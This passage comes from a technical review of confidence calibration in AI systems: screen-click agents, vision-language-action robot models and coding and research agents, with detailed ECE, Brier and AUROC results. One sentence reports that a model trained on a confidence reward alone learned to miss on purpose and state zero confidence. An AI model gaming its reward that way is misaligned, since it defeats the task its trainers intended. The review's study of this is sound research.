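A model's confidence scores may be reliable for answers but not for boxes. Results for the Qwen3-VL family do not settle this, because Xiao and colleagues measured the 4B model's ECE on questions about images, while Gare and colleagues report average precision for larger models on boxes. A tester could compare the two directly by having one model name objects and draw boxes around them in the same images, and obtaining both confidence scores in the same way. Grading the boxes at several IoU thresholds would then show how much of any difference comes from the stricter requirement on position.

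### Screen clicks

A software agent that operates a computer has to turn an instruction such as "save the file" into a point on the screen. Any point inside the right button works, so a click is either right or wrong and ordinary calibration metrics apply, though small buttons are harder to hit than large ones. These tests cover only the ability to find the target, since a click on the right button may still be the wrong step in a longer task.

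*Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software with high-resolution screens and small targets. Both token probability and stated confidence were higher than accuracy. Three of the models had ECEs of 0.481, 0.589 and 0.631.

#### Training confidence to peak at the centre

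Zhang and colleagues then trained a model, HyperClick, to state a confidence with each click. The target for that confidence is 0 if the click misses the button. If it hits, the target follows a Gaussian curve around the button's centre:

target = exp(−½ · [(dx / σx)² + (dy / σy)²]),

where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, and σx and σy are a quarter of the button's width and height. The model earns a reward for hitting the button and a further reward of 1 − (confidence − target)². After this training, the ECE was 0.249.

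The target isn't a probability of success, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't intend it as one. On a button 80 pixels wide, the target is 1 for a click in the centre, 0.61 for a click 20 pixels to the side, and 0.14 for a click just inside the edge, although all three work equally well. If a model's clicks always hit the button but were spread evenly over it, the average target would be 0.36.

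When a model is unsure where the button is, its best confidence is

chance of a hit × average target among hits.

A click with a 90% chance of hitting and an average target of 0.5 when it hits therefore gets the same score, 0.45, as one with a 45% chance of hitting that always lands in the centre when it hits. ECE compares confidence with actual hits, so a model that learned its target perfectly could still have a high ECE.

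Zhang and colleagues also tried a confidence target of 1 for any hit and 0 for any miss. This makes the confidence reward a Brier reward, like the one Damani and colleagues used for text answers, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. On an easier benchmark, accuracy was 92.7% with this target and 93.7% with the Gaussian one. These figures measure only accuracy, so the simpler target might still give better calibrated scores. When trained on the confidence reward alone, the model learned to miss and state a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to 2.1%.

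#### Measuring how far repeated clicks spread

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, estimate uncertainty without training the model or reading its token probabilities. They ask for the same click ten times with random sampling, then group nearby clicks into regions. The uncertainty score is a weighted sum of three measures:

- 0.6 × (1 − Σp²), where p is each region's share of the total region score;
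- 0.2 × the entropy of those shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1;
- 0.2 × (1 − the lead of the top region over the next one, divided by the top region's score).

Suppose seven clicks land on "Save" and three on "Save as", in regions of equal size. The three measures are 0.42, 0.88 and 0.43, and they combine into a score of 0.51. This doesn't mean the click has a 51% chance of being wrong. Like agreement among text answers, the score misses errors the model makes every time.

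On ScreenSpot-Pro, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.634 to 0.816 across six models. It was higher than token probability's AUROC in all four models where Wang and colleagues could compare them, including Holo1.5-7B (0.753 versus 0.698).

Wang and colleagues choose a cut-off for the score that limits the error rate among accepted clicks. For each cut-off, they count the errors in a labelled sample and calculate a 95% upper bound on the true error rate. If 25 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, the bound is about 33%, so this cut-off would satisfy a limit of 34%. They use the cut-off that accepts the most clicks while satisfying the limit. The bound is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance, so picking the most permissive of many can weaken it. But in their tests, the average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed below the limit.

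The limits that could be met were loose. The strictest reported for a combined system is 34%, and for one model, GTA1-7B, no cut-off met a limit of 42%. Passing the rejected clicks to a stronger model still improved accuracy. On their own, Holo1.5-7B was right 52.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 53.3%. A system that kept Holo1.5-7B's higher-confidence clicks and passed the rest to Gemini 3 Pro reached 58.7%.

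An error rate of 34% might be tolerable for opening menus, where the agent can try again, but not for approving payments. An agent could use a stricter cut-off for actions that it can't undo, but checking that cut-off requires labelled examples of such actions. Showing by the same method that the error rate is below 5% requires at least 59 accepted clicks with no mistakes.

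## Testing confidence in robot actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An episode contains many movements, and often nobody can tell whether the robot has succeeded until the end. Users therefore care whether the whole episode succeeds, but the probabilities inside a VLA describe only the next movement.

### How a VLA produces a movement

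OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, describes each robot movement with seven numbers. Six set the change in the gripper's position and angle, and the seventh opens or closes it. The model divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*). The robot moves according to the most probable bin for each number.

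Other VLAs produce continuous trajectories by flow matching, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*. Training mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise x₀:

mixture = (1 − τ) · x₀ + τ · a, with τ between 0 and 1.

A network learns to predict a − x₀, the direction from the noise to the movement, from the mixture. To produce a new movement, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps. Different noise can give a different trajectory, and the model doesn't output a probability for any of them.

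### Why a movement's probability is not the chance of success

The probability of a bin depends on its width, just as the height of a density depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model divides the range of a sideways movement into 256 bins, and its uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of two bins. That is less than 1% of the range and would often be harmless, but the most likely bin gets a probability of only about 0.20. The same uncertainty would give the most likely bin 0.38 with 128 bins and 0.10 with 512, although the robot's chance of success would be about the same in all three cases.

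Some choices also have no effect on the outcome. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-step task in which neither option for the second action earns a reward. A perfect model may give each option a probability of 0.5, although it always succeeds. Similarly, a robot arm that is moving without holding anything can open or close its gripper without affecting the outcome. Conversely, a model that has mistaken one cup for another can give a high probability to every movement towards the wrong cup.

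The probabilities a model assigns to its movements could still be useful if they tend to be higher in familiar situations, where the model also succeeds more often. Testing this requires comparing the probabilities with actual outcomes.

### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel made this comparison for four VLAs: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They used four task suites from LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. They also tested two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of the suites, for a total of 22 combinations of model and suite. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements per task, for 500 episodes. The confidence score was the average probability of the tokens the model selected for its first movement, and they calculated the ECE using 12 equal-size groups.

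The table shows the ECE for the uncompressed models, with the success rate in brackets. The suite called 10 contains longer tasks.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.088 (83%) | 0.060 (88%) | 0.151 (76%) | 0.381 (53%) |
| MolmoAct | 0.113 (86%) | 0.046 (94%) | 0.129 (85%) | 0.175 (77%) |
| UniVLA | 0.162 (97%) | 0.082 (96%) | 0.116 (96%) | 0.134 (93%) |
| NORA | 0.099 (89%) | 0.210 (96%) | 0.065 (88%) | 0.184 (67%) |

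Some of these errors are small. With about 42 episodes in each group, a perfectly calibrated model with OpenVLA's success rate on Spatial would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, unless the tester corrects for this. UniVLA on Spatial and NORA on Object had larger errors and nearly always succeeded, so their confidence scores must have been mostly too low.

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. Zollo and Zemel suggest this is because the first two models have tokens for each direction of motion, while the other two use compressed codes that the robot's software has to decode into movements.

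In all 22 combinations, however, the model's Brier score was worse than it would have been with a constant confidence equal to its success rate on that suite. For OpenVLA on Spatial the scores were close, at 0.150 for the model and 0.142 for the constant, but on the longer tasks they were 0.398 and 0.249. The constant has a slight advantage because it uses the success rate from the test itself. Even so, a user who knew how often the robot succeeded on a suite would have gained nothing by taking the model's confidence scores at face value.

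Calibration also depends on how the token probabilities are combined. The arithmetic mean had the lowest ECE on average, at 0.137. But for UniVLA, using only the most probable token lowered the ECE from 0.123 to 0.049, and for MolmoAct, using only the least probable one lowered it from 0.116 to 0.083. A different rule worked better for each of these models, which suggests that the average probability does not really estimate the chance of success.

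### Two ways to improve the first score

Zollo and Zemel had GPT-4o-mini write 20 versions of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and averaged the model's confidence across all 20. The robot still followed the original wording. OpenVLA's ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. For the other three models, which they tested only on Spatial, ECE hardly changed.

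Averaging confidence across wordings reduces the effect of any one wording, but it also mixes confidence in different movements. OpenVLA chose the same bins for all six directions of motion in only 10% to 43% of comparisons between a new wording and the original. Most of the differences were small, averaging about three to six bins. Even after averaging, only three of the 12 combinations tested had a better Brier score than the constant prediction, and by no more than 0.001.

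The other method was a separate Platt scaling for each of the seven numbers that make up a movement. The corrected score is

(1/7) · Σ σ(a_d · p_d + b_d),

where p_d is the probability of the selected bin for number d, and a_d and b_d are fitted to episode outcomes. A single map might not suit all seven numbers, because the gripper opens or closes in almost every demonstration while some wrist rotations are rare. The ECE of the separate probabilities differed by up to a factor of two, though no direction was consistently the best or worst.

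Zollo and Zemel fitted the maps on a random 20% of the episodes and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times for MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA. Separate scaling consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, in some cases by almost 20%. It also did better than temperature scaling and histogram binning. But both parts of each split contained the same ten tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the correction works on new tasks.

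### How confidence changes during an episode

A robot can often gather more information before doing anything risky, for example by moving its gripper above a glass without touching it. Zollo and Zemel therefore measured OpenVLA's confidence at 100 points in each episode. The ECE and Brier score improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The difference in average confidence between successful and failed episodes was also largest around the middle. UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

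The later decline occurs because the score measures the probability the model gives to its next movement, not the robot's chance of completing the task. If a robot knocks over a bottle and can't pick it up again, its chance of success is close to zero, but the model may still give a high probability to reaching for the fallen bottle or returning to its usual final position.

Averaging all the scores so far improved the Brier score throughout the episode, because failed episodes gradually got lower averages than successful ones. But the ECE generally got worse, because the averages for failed episodes were still much too high. An averaged score like this might be worth recalibrating.

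An average can also hide a short period of uncertainty just before a mistake. Tang and colleagues measured the spread of OpenVLA's bin probabilities and averaged it over each episode. On LIBERO's longer tasks, this average had an AUROC of 0.468 for predicting failure, slightly worse than chance. Their method instead uses the highest average over any short window and gives more weight to moments when the arm keeps reversing direction. It also gives the seven numbers different weights. The full method had the best AUROC on three of the four suites. Tang and colleagues tested only how well the score ranks simulated episodes, not whether it is calibrated.

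#### The problem of measuring progress in hindsight

The halfway point of an episode is known only after the episode ends, so a system that monitors a robot as it runs can't compare episodes at 50% progress. It has only the step number. LIBERO stops an episode when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it run until a time limit. Suppose one episode succeeds at step 120 and another fails at the limit of 300. Their halfway points are steps 60 and 150, so a comparison at 50% progress gives the failed episode 2.5 times as many steps.

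Zollo and Zemel describe their curves as an after-the-fact diagnosis and suggest that a working system could estimate progress from the images or from the usual length of the task. For a task with a wine bottle, they also sketch an alarm that stops the robot when it is close to an object and its confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task. In one episode the alarm would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over, but in another it would have interrupted a grasp that succeeded.

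#### Learning the chance of success from outcomes

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a separate network to predict success from everything the VLA has done so far. They use the Brier score to compare the network's prediction at each stage of the episode with the final outcome. The best possible prediction is the chance that this VLA will succeed from its current situation. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the value function and have standard methods for estimating it.

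The obvious training method labels every moment of a failed episode 0 and every moment of a successful one 1. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use temporal differences, which train each prediction to match the next one and only the last to match the outcome. For an episode with T steps, predictions f and outcome Y, the penalty is

Σ (f_t − f_(t+1))² + (f_T − Y)²,

with the sum running over all steps before the last. Suppose robots often pass through a situation from which 70% succeed. In an episode that later fails, the step before that situation then has a target of about 0.7 instead of 0, because the network has also learned from the other episodes.

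On the longer LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's average action probability had a Brier score of 0.364 and an AUROC of 0.48 as a predictor of success. A network that used only the same probabilities, but was trained on task outcomes with temporal-difference learning, reached 0.197 and 0.73 on tasks left out of its training. The action probabilities therefore contain information about success that is lost in a plain average.

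### Scoring the model's internal features

Flow-matching models have no token probabilities to average into a confidence score. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal features to check whether the robot's situation resembles those in successful demonstrations.

1. The VLA processes the image and instruction as usual. VLAConf averages its internal features and combines them with the state of the robot, such as the position of the arm and the opening of the gripper.
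2. A small network learns from successful demonstrations only. Each moment in a demonstration gets 64 random coin flips, coded +1 or −1, and the network tries to predict them from the features and the step number.
3. The size of the network's output becomes an unfamiliarity score, and VLAConf takes the average or maximum of these scores over the episode so far.
4. Platt scaling, fitted on completed episodes with known outcomes, turns the result into a probability of success.

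The method uses coin flips to count how often a situation has occurred. If a situation occurs n times with different random targets, the network's best prediction is their average, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. This is 1 for a situation that occurred once and 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign once the robot should have lifted something. The method assumes that familiar situations are more likely to end in success.

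Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf on three LIBERO suites with OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) and π0.5 (a flow-matching model). The table shows average Brier scores. The method with reworded instructions is Zollo and Zemel's, which can't be used on π0.5.

| Score | OpenVLA-OFT, before starting | OpenVLA-OFT, halfway | π0.5, before starting | π0.5, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | 0.170 | 0.165 | – | – |
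| VLAConf without the step number | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VLAConf | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.082 | 0.067 |

VLAConf was about 11 times as fast as running the model on many wordings. For π0.5, Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf halfway through the episode with other scores, including a constant equal to the success rate in the episodes used for fitting.

| Score for π0.5 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
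|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

A constant again has the lowest ECE, although VLAConf is by far the best at ranking. VLAConf's Brier score is only slightly better than logistic regression's.

Measuring progress in hindsight, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge doing, may have inflated VLAConf's results. They placed the halfway point of a successful episode at half the time to success, so failed episodes that ran to the time limit were scored at later steps. VLAConf takes the step number as an input, and a late step at "halfway" is a sign of failure. Without the step number, almost all the improvement between the start and the halfway point disappears. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the need to judge each situation by the stage of the task, which is also plausible.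 Scoring every episode at the same step would show how much of the advantage remains.

VLAConf also did well halfway through episodes in two harder versions of LIBERO, which change features such as lighting, camera positions and objects. On one of them, its Brier score for OpenVLA-OFT was 0.045, compared with 0.165 for reworded instructions. Before the first movement, though, the scores were almost equal, at 0.166 and 0.168. Huang and colleagues fitted the Platt scaling separately on labelled episodes from each altered suite, so the test doesn't show that a probability fitted in one setting remains calibrated in another.

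#### Asking an expert for help

In another test, π0.5 could briefly hand control to a stronger model when VLAConf's confidence was low. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of 300 episodes. With help in 10% of episodes, the success rate rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when a similar number of episodes got help at random. With help in 30% of episodes, the success rate was lower, at 92.0%.

Huang and colleagues chose exactly 10% of the episodes by ranking them on the highest risk score in a complete recording of each episode without help. They did not use the outcomes, but a robot at work can't rank its current episode against future episodes that haven't happened yet. A fair test would set the threshold using earlier episodes and accept however much help results.

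### Training the action probabilities on outcomes

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changes the VLA itself so that its action probabilities become a better sign of success. He pairs a moment from a successful episode with one from a failed episode of the same task, at a similar fraction of the total time. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the average token probabilities at the two moments, the penalty is

max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)².

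If the successful episode scores 0.8 and the failed one scores 0.7, the penalty is 0.01. It falls to zero once the difference reaches 0.2. Adding 0.1 to both scores doesn't change the penalty, so this training doesn't push the scores to match the frequency of success.

Godwin trained OpenVLA on 11,378 such pairs and tested it on 100 starting arrangements from LIBERO's longer tasks. AUROC, averaged over measurements at steps 130 and 260, was 0.739. With the least certain of the seven tokens as the measure, this average rose from 0.449 before training to 0.733 after it. These measurements don't depend on knowing when an episode will end, although the one at step 260 includes only episodes still running.

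The training also changed the robot's behaviour. Its success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs, but with 100 test arrangements this drop could be due to chance. A linear probe on the original model's features had an AUROC of 0.644 and left the movements unchanged. The 95% interval for CalVLA's advantage over this probe runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the probe may be nearly as good. Godwin tested only ranking and says calibration remains untested.

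### Ranking candidate movements

A verifier can also compare several possible movements before the robot makes one. In TokenPB, a method by Zhao and colleagues, a flow-matching model produces 16 candidate trajectories, each from different noise. The language part of the same model has learned from demonstrations to predict movements as tokens. TokenPB converts each candidate into tokens, scores it by the average log probability that the language part gives those tokens, and has the robot carry out the highest-scoring candidate.

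Picking among 16 candidates raised π0.5's average success rate on LIBERO from 96.5% to 98.4%. On physical robots, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of each task the robot completed, and the average for three models rose by 17.1 percentage points on four familiar tasks. In the simulator, successful episodes had higher scores than failed ones.

These results concern only ranking, since the score isn't meant to be a probability of success. It measures how typical a movement is of the demonstrations, so if there are two good ways around an obstacle, the more common one scores higher. Zhao and colleagues use the term "calibration error" in a proof, but there it means the difference between the model's log probabilities and those of the demonstrations.

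### Tests on physical robots

Simulators leave out sensor noise, delays and worn hardware. Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf on a physical robot arm, in 151 episodes across three tasks. The last column gives the Brier score for a constant confidence equal to each task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
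| Toy duck into a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the constant on any task. Huang and colleagues conclude that the score remains informative on physical robots, but most of the variation in their Brier scores comes from differences in task difficulty. With only 36 failures, two of them with the cup, the test is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

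Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used two larger sets of recordings from an earlier study. One has 532 episodes of a WidowX arm lifting and placing objects. The other covers 13 tasks for a Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Every episode of a given task ran for the same number of steps, so the success predictors could not infer the outcome from an episode's length. The results are for tasks they had not been trained on.

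| Score | WidowX, Brier | WidowX, AUROC | Franka, Brier | Franka, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average action probability | 0.282 | 0.48 | 0.294 | 0.48 |
| Network on action probabilities | 0.192 | 0.73 | 0.228 | 0.57 |
| Network on internal features | 0.153 | 0.71 | 0.215 | 0.68 |

With equal numbers of successes and failures, always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so both networks did better than a constant prediction on the Franka tasks. This is the best evidence so far that a learned score can help on a physical robot. But the scores fit a 50% success rate, so they would usually be too low for a robot that succeeds more often.

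The predictors also did not transfer between settings. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested a predictor trained on LIBERO on the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413. Each new robot or environment therefore seems to need its own labelled episodes, including failures, which can damage equipment. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time, it takes about 500 episodes in total to measure the success rate in each of five confidence groups with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Zollo and Zemel estimate that repeating their whole study on physical robots would take thousands of episodes.

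## Testing an agent's forecast that it will finish a task

An agent that repairs software, searches the web or works on a proof may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. As with robots, users mainly need to know the chance that the whole episode will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines the ideal confidence at step t as

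P(Y = 1 | history up to step t),

where Y is 1 if the episode ends in success. The history consists of the task, the agent's actions so far and the results of those actions. The target also depends on the agent's tools and budget, since an agent is more likely to find a proof in a week than in an hour.

### Why multiplying step confidences fails

Hathidara rejects single-step correctness as a target because a long task usually has many valid solutions. An agent looking for a bug can correctly start by reading the error log or by running the tests. Opening an irrelevant file wastes a step but may do no other harm.

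Even if a tester could grade every step, multiplying the step confidences would rarely give the chance of success. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 0.95 chance of being right. If the steps are independent and any error makes the task fail, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. But if the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

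Errors also tend to occur together. If an agent gets every step right on the 95% of tasks it understands and every step wrong on the rest, each step is right 95% of the time, and the agent also finishes 95% of tasks. Multiplying the confidences for each step gives the correct chance of finishing the task only if any error ruins the task and each confidence is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right.

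### Forecasts before, during and after coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to forecast success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. Each model attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model made the forecasts. In the first version, the forecasting agent gave its forecast before the attempt and could read the code but not run or change it. In the second, it reviewed the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. In the third, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before giving a probability.

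| Model and success rate | Forecast | Mean forecast minus success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | +0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | +0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | +0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | +0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
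| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | +0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | +0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

After reviewing its patches, Gemini gave them a 77% chance of working on average, but only 22% worked. Its average forecast before starting was 99%. Every Brier score in the table is worse than 0.25, the score from forecasting 50% on every task.

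Seeing the finished work did not clearly improve the forecasts. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt than after it, but the differences could be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. On a task about a browser's dark mode, the forecast before the attempt was 45%, because the agent did not know the exact name of a setting it would need. The forecast rose to 82% after the reviewer saw the patch, but the patch failed.

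#### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE for all three models, but the review cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. In one case, a patch that added a missing field to a search failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it 85%, while the reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results.

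A lower ECE could come from better detection of bad patches or from lower forecasts for every patch. For GPT, the new prompt mostly just lowered the forecasts, by an average of 0.11 for patches that worked and 0.12 for patches that failed. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews lowered the ECE much further, to 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the new prompt. Gemini's forecasts fell by 0.05 for working patches and 0.18 for failed ones, and Claude's fell by 0.08 and 0.16. These differences suggest that both models became better at telling working patches from failed ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

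Asking several models is not a safe substitute for checking. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

#### Losing confidence during the attempt

Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude's average forecast fell from 0.58 to 0.37 and then to 0.17, which is below its success rate of 0.27. GPT's fell from 0.67 to 0.47. The average forecasts for successful and failed attempts stayed within 0.05 of each other, so the decline did little to show which attempts would fail. The ECE still improved, from 0.32 to 0.19 for GPT, because the forecasts had started too high.

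### Early uncertainty in research tasks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They ran five open models on three sets of questions, with eight attempts per question, and had the agents state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, the success rate was 31% and the ECE was 0.46. At the end, mean confidence was 65% and the ECE was 0.34.

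The ranking improved much more than the calibration. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any token-probability measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. The average for stated confidence was still below 0.70 when the agent was 90% of the way through, then rose to 0.85 at the final step. That final AUROC is far better than the one for reviews of finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study, perhaps because an agent can check a proposed answer against the clues in the question, whereas those reviewers could not run the software's tests.

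Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors, then for laureates' schools, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. When it combined the clues, it found the right man, and its final confidence was 95%. Agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of attempts on BrowseComp, one of the question sets, with an average of 8.5 changes per attempt.

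Confidence correlated with success at less than 0.15 before the last change of direction, and at 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent knows more.

Early confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where actions can change files and earlier mistakes are harder to recover from. Three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through these tasks, and agents changed direction less often.

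For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the agent's final confidence and restarting if it is low. Flagging attempts with confidence below 0.9 at the halfway point caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged attempts failed, compared with 62% of all attempts. Using the same threshold at the end caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts failed. Restarting after a low final confidence also gave higher accuracy than making the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during an attempt, and took a similar number of steps.

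### Difficult tasks and long episodes

A score can have a high AUROC across many tasks without showing which attempts at a task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two coding tasks. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose every attempt at the easier task gets a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the harder one gets 0.1. There are ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

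| Pair | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easier task, failure on the harder one | 81 | Success has the higher score |
| Success and failure on the same task | 18 | Tie |
| Success on the harder task, failure on the easier one | 1 | Failure has the higher score |

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the score uses nothing that happens during an attempt. The score is also perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. It works very well for choosing which task to assign to the agent, but it can't help anyone decide which attempt to stop.

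To remove the effect of difficulty, the tester runs the same agent on each task several times and compares successes only with failures on the same task. For a task with s successes and f failures, there are s·f such pairs, so

within-task AUROC = Σ (s·f · AUROC for the task) / Σ (s·f).

In the example, this is 0.5. The test excludes tasks where every attempt has the same outcome, so it needs enough tasks with mixed results.

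In the large collections of coding attempts that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, at least 99.93% of all pairs of attempts involved different tasks or different models. The table shows AUROCs for predicting failure in about 80,000 attempts by three models. The predictions in the first row are based only on the same model's results in other attempts at the same task. Those in the other rows are based on the agent's behaviour so far.

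| Information used | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| Results of other attempts | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The later rows leave out attempts that had already ended, but the within-task figure also rose with time when the comparison included only attempts that lasted at least ten turns. Failures by weaker models were easier to predict. Across 17 models in another collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.85 also pools different questions. They ran each question eight times, so comparing runs of the same question could show how much of that figure reflects differences in difficulty.

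#### How length can imitate foresight

Pooling steps from episodes of different lengths creates a similar problem. Suppose one episode succeeds after 10 steps and another fails at a limit of 50. If each step is a separate case labelled with its episode's outcome, a score that falls by one at each step has an AUROC of 0.90. Most of the failed episode's steps come after step 10, so they get lower scores than any step of the successful one. Comparing the two episodes at the same step gives an AUROC of 0.5.

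Whether failed attempts are longer than successful ones depends on how the attempts are compared. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents on 500 tasks. For every agent, failed attempts were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful attempts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed ones.

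The first comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, and the second mixes agents, some of which may be both more thorough and more capable. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept the task and the model the same, a predictor that used only the length of the attempt so far had an AUROC of about 0.50 at each of four points in the first ten turns.

Measuring a forecast at a fraction of the attempt's final length causes a further error, as it did for robots, because that length is unknown while the agent is working. One published predictor had an AUROC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through an attempt but only 0.566 at a fixed turn about as far in. Kaddour and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used fractions, so early confidence might be even less informative in a working system than they found.

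#### Choosing tasks or stopping attempts

Knowing which tasks are hard can still save a lot of computation. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens, a system that chose tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 on average, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in turn. On another set of attempts, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising attempts did not improve on choosing tasks alone. To help there, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

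### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at every step its chance of completing the task. The main test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. During training, the agent attempted each task six times. It earned a reward for success and a Brier reward for each stated confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained with a Brier reward, but Hathidara scored each confidence against the outcome of the whole attempt. Hathidara tried four versions of this confidence reward.

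Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of the improvement came from learning to give low confidence. The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only about 5% of steps came from successful attempts. A constant confidence equal to that share of steps would also have had a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054.

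The first three steps give a better test, because the step number barely predicts the outcome there. AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training did not noticeably change how often the agent completed its tasks.

The improvement came from better ranking of tasks by how likely the agent was to finish them. At the first step, before the agent had any feedback, AUROC rose from 0.562 before training to between 0.642 and 0.700 afterwards. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps did not improve significantly, going from 0.606 to between 0.585 and 0.661. Over all steps, the step count predicted the outcome better than the trained confidence did.

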